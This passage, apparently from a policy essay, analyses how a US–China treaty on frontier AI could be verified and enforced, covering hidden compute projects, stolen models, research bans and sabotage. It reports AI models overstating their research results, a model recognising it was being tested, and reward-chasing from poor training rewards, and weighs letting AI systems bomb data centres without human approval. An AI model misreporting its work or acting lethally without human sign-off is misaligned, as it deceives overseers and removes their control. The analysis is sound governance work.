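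This seems the best answer for a treaty that governments want quickly, and Scher and Thiergart likewise think that physical access can often substitute for unfinished technology. But it would give a rival all of a laboratory's secrets, not just those that spies can steal. The leaks would also help a cheat, as Plan A's published algorithms would, because a hidden project could keep up with the frontier without a large research team. Whichever country was ahead would lose the most, and its consent would be the hardest to get. The proposal covers commercial laboratories, but neither government is likely to let the other's inspectors read the files of a military AI project.

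### How much of this exists

Researchers who propose these systems say that much of the technology is not ready. Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that the vast majority of the approaches they reviewed needed years of research before use. Baker and colleagues said in July 2025 that "many of these technologies have yet to be built or stress-tested", and that states could probably get round the hardware methods until research had made substantial progress. The Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) was somewhat more optimistic. It found that some agreements could rely on existing hardware, and that checking rules on AI in data centres appeared possible within a few years, given a serious effort.

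Work has since moved from papers to small trials. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) describes a May 2026 meeting where more than 100 researchers and engineers discussed how outsiders could gather evidence about AI systems without unrestricted access to them. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the engineering firm Amodo, describes two projects. Amodo is building a pilot that uses network taps and repeated calculations on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Lucid Computing, a startup, is fitting verification equipment to racks of H100 servers, where a government-funded team tries to defeat it and publishes the results, including failures. Both companies have an interest in the field's growth, but a sceptical government would want to see failures published.

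A rack is far smaller than a data centre with a million chips, and neither project has yet shown that its equipment would withstand interference from a government that owned the building. Daley wants American and Chinese experts to test candidate systems before governments settle their negotiating positions, measuring what each system detects, what secrets it reveals and how quickly it raises an alarm. The Group of Scientific Experts set a precedent by spending two decades developing and testing methods that later became part of the nuclear test ban's monitoring system. The United States and China could start such tests without agreeing on any limit. If they signed a treaty next year, however, inspectors would have to begin with sealed racks, interviews and access to company records, and add the new devices as they passed their tests.

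## What could a hidden project build?

Estimates of how many chips could stay hidden from a treaty's inspectors range from about 10,000 to more than two million H100-equivalents. The danger from such a stock would depend on how quickly it could train a frontier model and how much of the work its owner could copy from others.

### Training time

An H100 performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in training, or 40% of its rated speed. At that speed, training runs would take the following times.

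| Hidden chips (H100-equivalents) | 10^24 operations | 10^25 | 10^26 | 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days | 7.9 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days |
| 500,000 | 1.4 hours | 14 hours | 6 days | 58 days |
| 1,500,000 | 28 minutes | 5 hours | 2 days | 19 days |

Even the smallest project here would take three days to exceed the MIRI draft's ceiling of 10^24 operations, so the ceiling restrains only developers whose chips the inspectors can see.

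Frontier models also need less compute than most outsiders had assumed. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. A state with 100,000 hidden chips, about 0.5% of the world's stock at the end of 2025, could train such a model in a month. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of the disclosure, Kaplan also thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without a single run above 10^26 operations.

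California and New York both use a threshold of 10^26 operations in their laws on frontier developers. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports a warning from Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish that this threshold alone could miss some capable models. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 since June. A treaty with a cap of 10^26 would have permitted most of the Claude models released in 2026.

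The strongest models may have taken more compute. On the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) called the disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that rely on monitoring compute. Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" need not include Anthropic's largest models, and considered a case where one of them, Fable 5, needed 3 × 10^26 operations. He guesses that the model Anthropic plans to start training in January 2027 will take about 1.5 × 10^27. On 100,000 hidden chips, the Fable 5 run would last three months and the 2027 run 14 months. If Nesov is right, a project of that size could match the best models of mid-2026 fairly quickly but would struggle to keep up with the next generation.

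### Why one run isn't enough

The final training run comes after a long programme of experiments, and size alone may not make up for weak methods. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* gives the example of Grok 4, which xAI pre-trained on more data than any earlier model. But it wasn't markedly better than smaller rivals, and some people suspect that it lacked their improvements in method.

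Post-training requires experiments too. OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 and still got better results in coding and search, by putting more effort into post-training. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* explains that OpenAI couldn't simply do the same with the larger GPT-4.5, because scaling up post-training requires a lot of testing and high-quality data, which take time.

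If the final run uses a tenth of the programme's compute, a model whose final run takes 10^26 operations requires 10^27 in all, so the time to build it is given one column further right in the table. A project with 500,000 chips would need two months, and one with 100,000 would need about ten. With 10,000 chips it would take almost eight years, by which time many of the chips would have failed. Having to repeat the final run would add 290 days with 10,000 chips but only six days with 500,000.

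A hidden project that aimed only to match a known model could use existing methods and skip many of the experiments needed to find new ones. It would still have to get those methods working on its own chips, perhaps at several small sites with slow connections between them.

Research can also continue on much less compute, but more slowly. Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that capping capabilities research at 15% of each company's compute from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. In their example, a company that isn't slowing down uses 64% of its compute for this research, so a cut of more than fourfold would cause a delay of only one year. A hidden project would face a deeper cut, since it might have a hundredth of a large company's chips.

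Running the finished model also takes chips. Nesov guesses that Anthropic's Opus 4 models use about 450 billion parameters for each fragment of a word they produce, which means 9 × 10^11 operations per fragment at two operations per parameter. Chips are much less efficient at generating text than at training. If an H100 reached only 5% of its rated speed, it would produce about 55 fragments a second, enough for one fast-working copy of the model. A project with 10,000 of these chips could run about 10,000 copies or train a successor, but it couldn't do both at full speed. Ten thousand copies working around the clock on hacking or research would be a serious asset to a government, but far too few to transform its economy.

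### Starting from somebody else's model

A state that steals a trained model, or downloads a published one, skips the most expensive step of development. It can then improve the model through post-training, which can add a great deal of capability for little compute. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, a version that was given more training in reasoning and could think for longer before answering. With a small amount of extra compute, scores rose from 48% to 77% on graduate-level science questions and from 50% to 95% on hard mathematics problems.

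Kaplan's figures support the same conclusion. They compare each model's pre-training loss, which measures how badly it predicts text before post-training, with its score on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. 机器之心 reports that the loss barely changed between OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3, from 0.904 to 0.902, while the index score rose from 127 to 149. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss, 0.876, but scored only 137.

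Suppose a state steals a model that took 10^26 operations to train, and adds 10^25 of post-training. With 10,000 chips, the post-training would take 29 days, while doing both the training and the post-training would take about 320. The project would exceed the MIRI draft's separate limit on post-training, 10^23 operations, in seven hours. Such a theft would make the lowest estimates of hidden chips much less reassuring, because even the smallest project would start near the frontier.

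No treaty could recall models whose parameters companies have already published, such as DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, since anyone may have kept a copy. The best models of 2026 are better protected because their developers keep the parameters private. Under Plan A, even the researchers who work on a model couldn't see its parameters directly, according to the blog Planned Obsolescence.

Post-training also takes more than chips. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, which are practice tasks that reward a model for good results, and a thief who took only the parameters would have to build a substitute. Poorly designed rewards can teach a model to chase its score instead of doing what people want. Kaplan argues that if a limit covered only pre-training, developers would train smaller models and use much more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. In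 Anthropic's tests of four models from 2026, the larger ones misbehaved less, with average scores falling from 3.19 for the smallest to 2.67 for the largest. Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary, partly because the largest model was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested. But a hidden project short of chips would have the same reason to rely on smaller models and more reinforcement learning, and fewer outsiders would be there to notice if something went wrong.

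### How better methods wear down a cap

So far the methods have stayed fixed. If better methods reduce the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of $g$ each year, a project with $G$ times too little compute catches up with today's frontier after

$$T = \frac{\ln G}{\ln g}$$

years. A hundredfold gap is a useful case, because it separates the MIRI draft's ceiling of 10^24 operations from the 10^26 in Kaplan's disclosure. The estimates of $g$ vary. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), put it at about six. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three lower ones: a guess of about four by Dario Amodei in 2025, about three from a study of open models, and an Epoch AI estimate that the compute needed halves every eight months.

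| Fall in compute needed each year | Years to close a hundredfold gap |
|---|---|
| Sixfold | 2.6 |
| Fourfold | 3.3 |
| Threefold | 4.2 |
| 1.8-fold (a third of the sixfold pace) | 7.7 |

The last row assumes that a treaty slows research to a third of its pace. Methods would then improve 1.8-fold a year instead of sixfold (the cube root of six, because gains compound), and the gap would take three times as long to close, which adds about five years. To gain the same five years by lowering the cap alone, while methods still improved sixfold a year, negotiators would have to lower it almost 10,000-fold, which would rule out a great deal of ordinary computing.

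A small project might gain less from new methods than these rates suggest, since many methods work best in large runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a network design that saves about a tenth of the compute in a run of 10^20 operations but three quarters in a run of 10^25. Companies have measured their progress while their training runs were growing, so part of the gain came from growth that a hidden project couldn't match.

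Davidson thinks the correction is small, because companies probably measure their progress every few months, and their training runs grow little in that time. In another invented example, covering a whole year, new methods look three times as efficient in a larger run but 2.5 times as efficient at the old size. At 2.5-fold a year, the hundredfold gap would take five years to close instead of 4.2. But Davidson's judgment is about a leading company whose compute stops growing. A hidden project may train at a hundredth of the frontier's scale, where methods designed for the largest runs could lose much more of their advantage. Nobody outside the companies has good data on how much these methods lose at smaller scales, and Davidson wants the companies to publish it.

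### Limiting the research

Chip controls alone would not stop people from developing new methods. MIRI cites early research which found that people had developed and tested about two-thirds of recent innovations with less computing power than 16 H100s provide. About two-thirds also took fewer than 10^22 operations, which 16 H100s can perform in 18 days. The MIRI draft leaves clusters and runs of that size unmonitored, so even perfect chip controls would block only about a third of such innovations.

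However, a method that works in a small experiment may fail in a large one, so developers have to test it at increasing scale before committing months of computing to it. These tests can take much more computing than coming up with the method did, and inspectors have a better chance of noticing them.

The MIRI draft's list of approved techniques is meant to keep new methods off monitored chips. The list would start with all the major methods known when the treaty began, and inspectors, probably with software, would check the code for each monitored run against it. A new method in the code would be evidence of banned research. A cheat could then test whether new methods work at scale only on hidden chips, which would leave fewer of those chips for training.

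The treaty could also restrict researchers by placing auditors inside the companies that used to do the research it bans. OpenAI, for example, might switch to only building products around existing models, while a few American and Chinese auditors checked that its staff weren't doing forbidden research. The American nuclear industry provides a precedent, as each power station has two resident government inspectors.

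Inspectors could also keep track of the most important people. The leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, and a MIRI researcher guesses that progress in frontier methods would fall to about a third of its present rate if the top 500 researchers stopped. He acknowledges that this is a gut estimate, though it happens to match the last row of the table. Two large governments could manage to watch 500 known people, but monitoring would work less well if one of them ran the secret project, since it could give its own experts plausible cover jobs and control what foreign inspectors learned about them.

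MIRI's researchers don't yet have a precise definition of the banned research or a settled way to verify the ban. Defining the research is hard because a company that makes its chatbot cheaper to run may find a technique that also makes training cheaper, and a mathematician working on a general optimisation problem may not be thinking about AI at all. A broad definition would catch a lot of harmless work, and officials would probably stop enforcing it strictly, while a narrow one would let a cheat disguise forbidden research as something else. The ban therefore looks better suited to slowing research than to stopping it, though slowing it is still valuable.

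### When AI does the research

All of these limits on people assume that people do the research. MIRI's researcher wrote that, as far as he knew, AI wasn't yet good enough to drive progress. He expected verification to be harder once it was, which was one of his main reasons for wanting an agreement soon. The evidence on whether AI can drive progress has since changed.

METR, an independent group that tests AI systems, sent staff to work inside Anthropic for eleven weeks in 2026. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. On the main benchmark index, the increase was 1.9-fold, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other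 ways of analysing the data gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. METR's staff guess that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers, so outsiders can't fully check METR's reasoning.

If Anthropic's pace of progress doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, the company would have reached only 1.2 times its original pace without AI. AI therefore made progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. That is a big change, but human researchers are still essential.

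It is less clear whether anyone has trained a model that can substantially automate AI research. Once someone has, the MIRI draft would no longer be enough. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), found it plausible that Anthropic's models of July 2026 had crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that the research skills of publicly available models are becoming harder to measure. One reason is that the tests become too easy. On a benchmark that asks AI to reproduce published research results, the success rate rose from about 20% to the top of the scale in fifteen months, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*.

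AI looks less capable in tests of original research. In October 2026, Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results. In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues had AI agents investigate two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had posed the questions rejected both results. Jakub Pachocki describes something similar inside OpenAI, saying that AI isn't yet "driving an actual research program" but does help turn an idea into something that works (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Exploring Perplexity and How to Pace the Frontier*).

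That kind of help already makes a project easier to hide, because fewer people need to know about it. Suppose inspectors have a 5% chance of noticing each expert who disappears into secret work. If the project recruits 20 experts, inspectors have a 64% chance of noticing at least one disappearance. If it recruits five, the chance is only 23%. Interviews and whistleblowers also become less useful when fewer people know about the project.

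A hidden project would probably gain less from AI than Anthropic has, though. AI systems doing research need experiments as much as human researchers do, and those experiments take chips that the project could otherwise use for training. The project would also need its own copy of a strong model, since a company that sells access to one on monitored chips can see what customers ask it to do. So as AI takes over more of the research, inspectors gain less from watching experts and more from finding hidden chips and preventing model theft.

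Human researchers may not remain essential for long. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads METR's findings as showing no clear bottleneck, and says a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own successors, less than a year away. The failed attempts at original research are a reason to doubt that date. Still, if a treaty takes several years to negotiate, negotiators cannot assume that human researchers will remain essential.

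### Halt everything, or keep the lawful projects ahead?

A treaty can respond to a possible secret project by stopping everyone and trying to make secret progress as slow as possible, as the MIRI draft does. Alternatively, it can let inspected projects continue so that a secret one stays behind them, as in Plan A.

Under a halt, the best legal model stops improving, so a hidden project only has to surpass it once. Suppose that model took 3 × 10^26 operations to train, and the project can use a tenth of its yearly computing for one training run. With 100,000 chips, that run comes to about 1.3 × 10^26 operations, so the project needs training methods 2.4 times as efficient. If efficiency grows 1.8-fold a year, that takes about a year and a half. With 10,000 chips, the project needs a 24-fold improvement, which takes more than five years. These times are probably too short, because the 1.8-fold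 rate is for all the world's researchers except the top 500, and a secret team would be far smaller. A stolen model would shorten the times.

After that, the cheating state would have the most capable AI in the world, and perhaps nobody else would know. Superintelligence might still take many more years, or be impossible with so few chips. But a government that worries mainly about its rival would consider even a modest secret lead the worst feature of a halt.

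Plan A would give the lawful projects overwhelmingly more compute. In its scenario for 2029, a hidden project has 500,000 chips and the lawful projects have about 200 million, roughly half of which do AI research. The hidden project would therefore have about 200 times less compute for research, and would be behind even if both sides had the same methods. It could get ahead only if the lawful projects held back, which they do in the mid-2030s, when the two governments freeze the capability limit at about the level of the most gifted humans. If a model at that level required all the lawful projects' research compute, the hidden project would take about nine years to close a 200-fold gap at 1.8-fold a year, and less than five at threefold. If the model required much less compute, the hidden project would reach the limit sooner.

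The drawback of this design is that everyone learns the methods. Planned Obsolescence describes total research transparency, in which any AI researcher could see or try anything that any other could. The writer, who works at METR, thinks this would greatly simplify oversight. METR's staff had to justify each question to the companies in advance, which left little room to find problems nobody had thought of. With full transparency, thousands of outsiders, including rivals with the best expertise, could see whether a company was following the rules. But the companies would lose extremely valuable secrets, and the United States would give up much of its lead over China.

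Publication would also help a hidden project directly. If training efficiency improved sixfold a year, four years of open research would let a secret run of 10^26 operations match a run of about 10^29 using the starting year's methods. If a halt reduced the pace to a third, the same run would match one of about 10^27. Plan A would address this by having lawful projects improve mainly by using more chips while regulators hold back advances in method, since a hidden project can copy a published algorithm but not a data centre. Some advances would also be hard to copy, such as huge collections of training environments or methods tuned to particular chips.

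Kaplan's figures weaken this defence. As backslashN points out, Plan A treats published methods as fairly safe because inspectors would be watching every cluster large enough to exploit them. If 100,000 chips are large enough, that assumption may already be false. Another reader replied that hidden projects now look easier than Plan A assumed, so a pause could not last as long. That is a fair criticism of the schedule, but the comparison between lawful and hidden projects holds up better, because any fall in the resources needed to build a frontier model also helps the lawful projects, which have far more chips.

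The extra chips are a danger if the deal collapses, as Davidson pointed out in the earlier criticism of Plan A. Some supporters of a slowdown would therefore restrict the supply of chips and leave research fairly free. That would leave less computing power to seize in an open breach, but it would also shrink the lawful projects' advantage over a hidden one.

The choice depends largely on which failure a government fears more. If one secret superintelligence would be a catastrophe whoever built it, a halt with strict limits on research is safer, because ten more years of lawful work would spread better methods that hidden projects could use. If the government mainly fears that a rival will gain a decisive lead, letting lawful frontier development continue protects it better. A government with both fears might reasonably start with a halt, while hidden projects are still weak, and decide later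 whether to let lawful work resume. To make that decision, it would need a way to tell how far a hidden project could have progressed.

### Building a shadow project

MIRI describes a way to test what a hidden project could build. International authorities would run a closely supervised "shadow" project that tried to develop AI with only as many chips as they thought a secret project might have. If the shadow project made a breakthrough on 50,000 chips, for example, governments would know that a secret project could do the same, and could lower the training limits or search harder for hidden projects.

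MIRI's researcher has mixed feelings about the idea. It resembles hiring people to attack your own computer systems, which is ordinary good security. But it could also lead the honest parties to "chase a ghost off of a cliff" by building what they had banned, in response to a rival who might not exist. And if international supervision could make such work safe, there would be less need for a halt.

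The authorities might avoid the most dangerous part of a shadow project by stopping before the largest training run. Kaplan notes that developers can use pre-training loss to forecast how strong a model will be. The project could test new methods in a series of small runs, measure how fast the loss falls as the runs grow, and estimate what a much larger run would produce. The forecast would miss any gains a cheat could make through reinforcement learning, which has recently improved models a great deal.

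The result would also be only as accurate as the estimate of hidden chips. MIRI's range, from 10,000 to 500,000, spans a factor of 50. At 1.8-fold a year, a shadow project on 10,000 chips would be about six and a half years behind a cheat with 500,000. Running the shadow project on 500,000 chips would avoid false reassurance, but it would mean doing the most advanced AI research in the world under a treaty meant to stop it. Every new method would also be a target for spies from the states the project was supposed to watch.

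## What would follow once a violation was found?

Inspectors exposed North Korea's false nuclear declaration within months, but other governments never found a response that stopped the country from building nuclear weapons. Fred Iklé, a strategist who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, had warned of this kind of failure in his 1961 article "After Detection—What?" He argued that detection does not deter a government that thinks it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction". Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, notes that people usually remember the question as rhetorical, although Iklé assessed several answers.

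The earlier model of deterrence assumed that timely detection stops a project. If other states respond effectively to a detected violation with probability $r$, a cheat is stopped with probability $d \times r$. Take the earlier example of a project that costs 5 and has an even chance of winning a prize of 1,000 if nobody stops it, with a penalty of 20 if somebody does. Cheating then has a negative expected value only when $d \times r$ exceeds about 95%. Even if inspectors caught every violation, they would not deter a government that put the chance of an effective response at 50%.

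### From a warning sign to a decision

The first sign of a secret AI project would probably be ambiguous, such as an unexplained cooling system or a shipment of chips that never arrived. Analysts would check it, the accuser would ask for an explanation and then for access, and the two sides would argue about what inspectors saw. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues gives an accused state five days to answer an inquiry. MIRI describes challenge inspections on a 24-hour timeline. The other times below are guesses.

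| Step | Quick response (days) | Slow response (days) |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts check the first sign | 7 | 60 |
| The accused state answers an inquiry | 5 | 5 |
| Inspectors reach the site | 1 | 14 |
| The two sides dispute the findings | 7 | 60 |
| Governments choose and prepare a response | 7 | 90 |
| Total | 27 | 229 |

A project with 100,000 hidden H100-equivalents would need about 29 days for a training run of 10^26 operations. The quick response would arrive two days before the run ended if the sign appeared on the first day. Even a project with 10,000 chips could complete almost 8 × 10^25 operations before the slow response arrived.

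Past disputes have often taken longer than the slow response. In 1983, American satellites found a large radar that the Soviet Union was building near Krasnoyarsk in violation of a treaty on missile defences. Soviet leaders admitted the violation in 1989. The National Institute for Public Policy's *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* covers this case along with Germany after the Treaty of Versailles, Iraq and North Korea. In June 2025, the International Atomic Energy Agency's board found that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement, but it did not report this to the Security Council until September 2026.

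The MIRI draft could also be slow because its Executive Council has to approve challenge inspections and confirm violations by consensus. This apparently lets either founding member, the United States or China, block an inspection of its own sites. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a better rule, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council vote to stop it. The equivalent for a two-member council would be to let either member start an inspection and require both to cancel it.

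A treaty could also require a state to shut down its chips while a suspected violation is being resolved. In MIRI's summary of the draft, this already applies to declared sites. Inspectors can pause a monitored run that alarms them, and a facility must shut down if they can't verify what its chips are doing. Extending the rule to suspected sites would be cheap compared with most alternatives. If an hour on an H100 is worth $2, idling 100,000 of them for ten days costs $48 million, which the accuser could repay if the suspicion proved false. A state that refused to shut down would keep its project running, but would give other governments a clearer reason to act.

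Those governments would still have to believe the evidence. Roberts describes American accusations that failed to persuade allies, including the Reagan administration's claim that the Soviet Union and its proxies were using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and South-East Asia. After bombing a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan, the Clinton administration failed to convince critics that the factory had been doing weapons work. Roberts adds that some allies may have found it more convenient to dispute the evidence than to join in punishing anyone. Shared inspectors would help with honest doubts, but not with a reluctance to punish.

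### Denial, punishment and restoring the balance

Deterrence can work by denial, which means convincing an adversary that it will fail, or by punishment, which means convincing it that the consequences of success will outweigh the gains. The Center for a New American Security (2018) draws this distinction for war, and it also applies to treaties. Sabotaging a training run is denial, and a trade embargo is mostly punishment.

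Punishment is the weaker of the two when the prize is very large. It also has a timing problem with AI, because a government that expects superintelligence to make it dominant will also expect to be able to end any sanctions once it succeeds. The threat of a ten-year embargo may then deter it no more than the threat of one that lasts until the project finishes.

In a 1960 RAND study, *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, Iklé distinguished military responses that only restore the situation that would have existed without the treaty from responses that go further. Restoration alone is a weak deterrent, because a state gains if its cheating goes undetected and otherwise ends up where it would have been without the treaty. Iklé summed up the cheat's view as "heads you lose, tails we're even". To deter cheating, the injured states have to show that they are willing to spend more on defence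 and risk a more intense arms race.

For a treaty on frontier AI, restoration would mean that the honest party resumes training. This might not bring the two sides level, because the violator would have a head start and the honest party would have to reassemble its research teams. Going beyond restoration would mean racing harder than before the treaty. A government that signed because it feared losing control of superintelligence would find it hard to threaten this, since carrying out the threat would bring about what it feared. A rival would probably find the threat more believable from a government that worried mainly about falling behind.

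### Sanctions and trade

Iklé expected sanctions to work better on cautious violators than on adventurous ones, and he expected governments to struggle to keep sanctions in place as other policies began to seem more important. But sanctions can help. According to Roberts, the American negotiator Robert Gallucci credited them with helping to persuade North Korea to make the decisions Washington wanted in the 1990s nuclear crisis.

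In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib (2026) propose that the United States threaten to throttle trade to get a deal, since they think China will not accept a slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place. The same threat could later help enforce the deal. It has some advantages over bombing, because a government can restrict trade within days, tighten the restrictions in steps, and remove them if the accusation turns out to be wrong.

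However, a project that already has its chips, electricity and staff can carry on under an embargo. Suppose the violator loses 10 units a month under the embargo, in the same arbitrary units as the prize, and the project needs three more months. The violator then loses 30 units before the project finishes, which is more than a prize of 20 but very little compared with a prize of 1,000. Trade pressure therefore suits small violations, such as a model slightly over the limit, and long projects that still need imported parts.

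Trade restrictions would also hurt the country that imposed them, and its companies would lobby against them. Other countries might not join in. Roberts observes that Middle Eastern members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty showed little interest in North Korea's violation, and East Asian members showed little in Iraq's. If MIRI is right about the danger, a secret bid for superintelligence would threaten everyone. But if China or the United States slightly exceeded the limit, most other countries would see a quarrel between two powers they wanted to keep trading with.

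### Permission to sabotage

Article XII of the MIRI draft lets states act on credible evidence that someone is trying to develop superintelligence. They can restrict trade, freeze assets, refuse visas or appeal to the UN Security Council. In an extreme case, they can carry out a narrow cyber or military attack on the facilities. They must first exhaust the alternatives, except in an emergency. They must also limit the harm to others, explain their reasons publicly and stop when the forbidden work stops. The Executive Council reviews whether the attack was necessary and proportionate.

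The article would make sabotage easier to defend diplomatically, and a government that had signed it could hardly claim that attacks on such projects were always illegal. But the target might still not accept the attack. The review could also end in deadlock if the council had only two members, since they would be the attacker and the target.

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which rivals deter bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage, requires no treaty. AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed it in March 2025 and named it after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The sabotage could start with covert interference in a training run and escalate to cyberattacks on power or cooling, then to strikes on data centres. This is deterrence by denial. The sabotage would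 keep the violator from achieving dominance, so deterrence doesn't depend on making the violator suffer more than dominance is worth.

Critics point out that governments may struggle to judge how far a rival has got, and may also disagree about what counts as a bid for dominance. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticises a similar threat in Plan A, arguing that nuclear deterrence has a much clearer trigger. Radar can detect a missile launch, and each side knows that the other's radar can. The signal for a dangerous AI project would be more like a verdict from a panel of experts who often disagree. A treaty would help by setting a fixed limit on training runs, which both governments could monitor and inspectors could report if anyone exceeded it. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction is therefore probably more stable as a way to enforce a treaty than as a substitute for one.

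Sabotage also has to reach enough of the project. A cyberattack that only crashes the computers destroys the work done since the developer last saved the model, which may be only a few hours' worth. Physical attacks do more lasting damage, but only to sites the attacker knows about. If a project has 20 sites with 5,000 chips each and the attacker destroys 15, the other five still have 25,000 chips. They could finish a training run of 10^25 operations in about 12 days, compared with three days for all 20. After training ends, destroying the chips limits how many copies of the model its owner can run, but the model may already be stored elsewhere.

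### Chips within the rival's reach

Plan A tries to avoid a shooting war by making data centres easy to destroy. AI Futures Project calls this mutually assured compute destruction, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, explains it in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. New American chips would stop working unless China kept sending them a code, and new Chinese chips would need a code from the United States. Each country would also build its new data centres near the other. For example, American ones could be in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. If the deal broke down, each side could seize the other's nearby data centres, though the staff would presumably destroy the chips first to prevent their capture.

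Finding host countries could be difficult. Mowshowitz quotes a reader who can't imagine Canadian voters accepting thousands of Chinese data centres, especially if Canada is chosen because the United States could easily attack them there. Mowshowitz doesn't think this is an especially hard part of the plan if the economics work. Kokotajlo says other countries could take Canada's place, and some would welcome the money and the influence over AI.

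In *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson doubts that either country would carry out its threat to destroy the other's data centres. A nuclear power holds back from attacking because its rival would retaliate. He argues that even if the United States had broken the deal, China would likewise hold back from destroying American data centres because it would then lose its own.

Suppose China assigns a value of 1,000 to avoiding an American superintelligence that goes badly for China, and destroying the American data centres would make that outcome 20 percentage points less likely. Destroying them would then be worth 200. China would probably act if it valued its own data centres at 50 and expected to lose them, but not if it valued them at 300. The loss grows every year as the economy comes to depend on AI. Davidson notes that it would eventually include chip factories and robots too,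 since a country that kept those could quickly rebuild its data centres. The benefit shrinks if the Americans have already copied their model and methods to a safe place. If destroying the data centres then lowered the chance of the bad outcome by only five points, the benefit would be 50, and China would have no clear reason to act even if its own loss were only 50.

Kokotajlo accepts that destroying compute would cause huge losses and considers this useful, because governments would otherwise threaten to do it over tariffs. He thinks they should do it only to prevent something worse, and settle lesser disputes through ordinary diplomacy. This is a reasonable aim, but it means that the threat deters only violations that look catastrophic at the time. A state that exceeded the limit by a little more each year might never provoke other governments to carry out the threat.

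The critic of Plan A also worries about other uses of the threat. If China's economy depended less on AI chips than America's did, China might gain by triggering mutual destruction for reasons unrelated to AI safety. Either side might also fear that the other's leader was unstable. One of Plan A's authors replies that the arrangement would still be better than no deal, and invites proposals for a better way to settle disputes.

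The threat also works poorly against secret projects, because hidden chips would be at home and run without foreign codes, so neither side could switch them off. If the United States responded to a hidden Chinese project by destroying China's lawful data centres, and China retaliated, the lawful projects meant to stay ahead of the hidden one would lose most of their chips, while the hidden chips would survive. The arrangement works better against an open breach, where the violator uses the declared chips.

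### A violator with nuclear weapons

Israel or the United States has bombed nuclear sites in Iraq, Syria and Iran. None of those countries had nuclear weapons, and nobody has bombed North Korea's sites since it tested one. The two states that matter most to an AI treaty both have nuclear weapons, so these strikes are weak evidence about whether either would attack the other's data centres.

The National Institute for Public Policy (2021) asked, among other questions, whether the violator and the enforcer differed in how much they had at stake. A government that thought a rival was weeks from superintelligence might believe its own survival was at stake and accept a serious risk of war. It would not accept that risk over a training run moderately above the limit, and its rival would know that. The threat of military force is therefore credible mainly in the most extreme cases, when the attacker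 also has the least time to check the evidence.

James Fearon argues that AI will not make nuclear deterrence useless. If he is right, a state that can still retaliate after its rival builds a more powerful AI has less need to strike first. This offers some reassurance to a government that mainly fears domination, but not to one that fears nobody will control the AI, since nuclear weapons may not deter a system with nothing to lose from their use.

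### Attacking the wrong building

In the earlier example, one alarm raised the estimated chance of cheating from 5% to 30%. A government that attacked after every such alarm would hit an innocent target about seven times in ten. If a second, independent check with the same accuracy also indicated cheating, the estimate would rise to 77%, and a third would raise it to 96%. A treaty could tie its responses to these levels, for example by requiring access after one alarm and a shutdown after two, and reserving force for cases where at least three checks indicate cheating and the state still refuses to stop.

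The checks have to be independent for this to work. If three agencies rely on the same informant, their agreement adds almost no evidence. Each check also takes time, which is another reason to switch off a suspect's chips during the checks.

Davidson suggests that Plan A could overcome leaders' hesitation by letting highly reliable AI systems bomb data centres without human approval when they detect a violation. This would make the threat faster and more credible, but any mistake would do great harm. If such a system had a one in 10,000 chance of a false alarm each day, it would have about a 31% chance of at least one false alarm over ten years. A rival could also try to trigger a false alarm. An automatic power cut that engineers could reverse would be far safer and would keep much of the speed.

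### States outside the treaty, and states that leave

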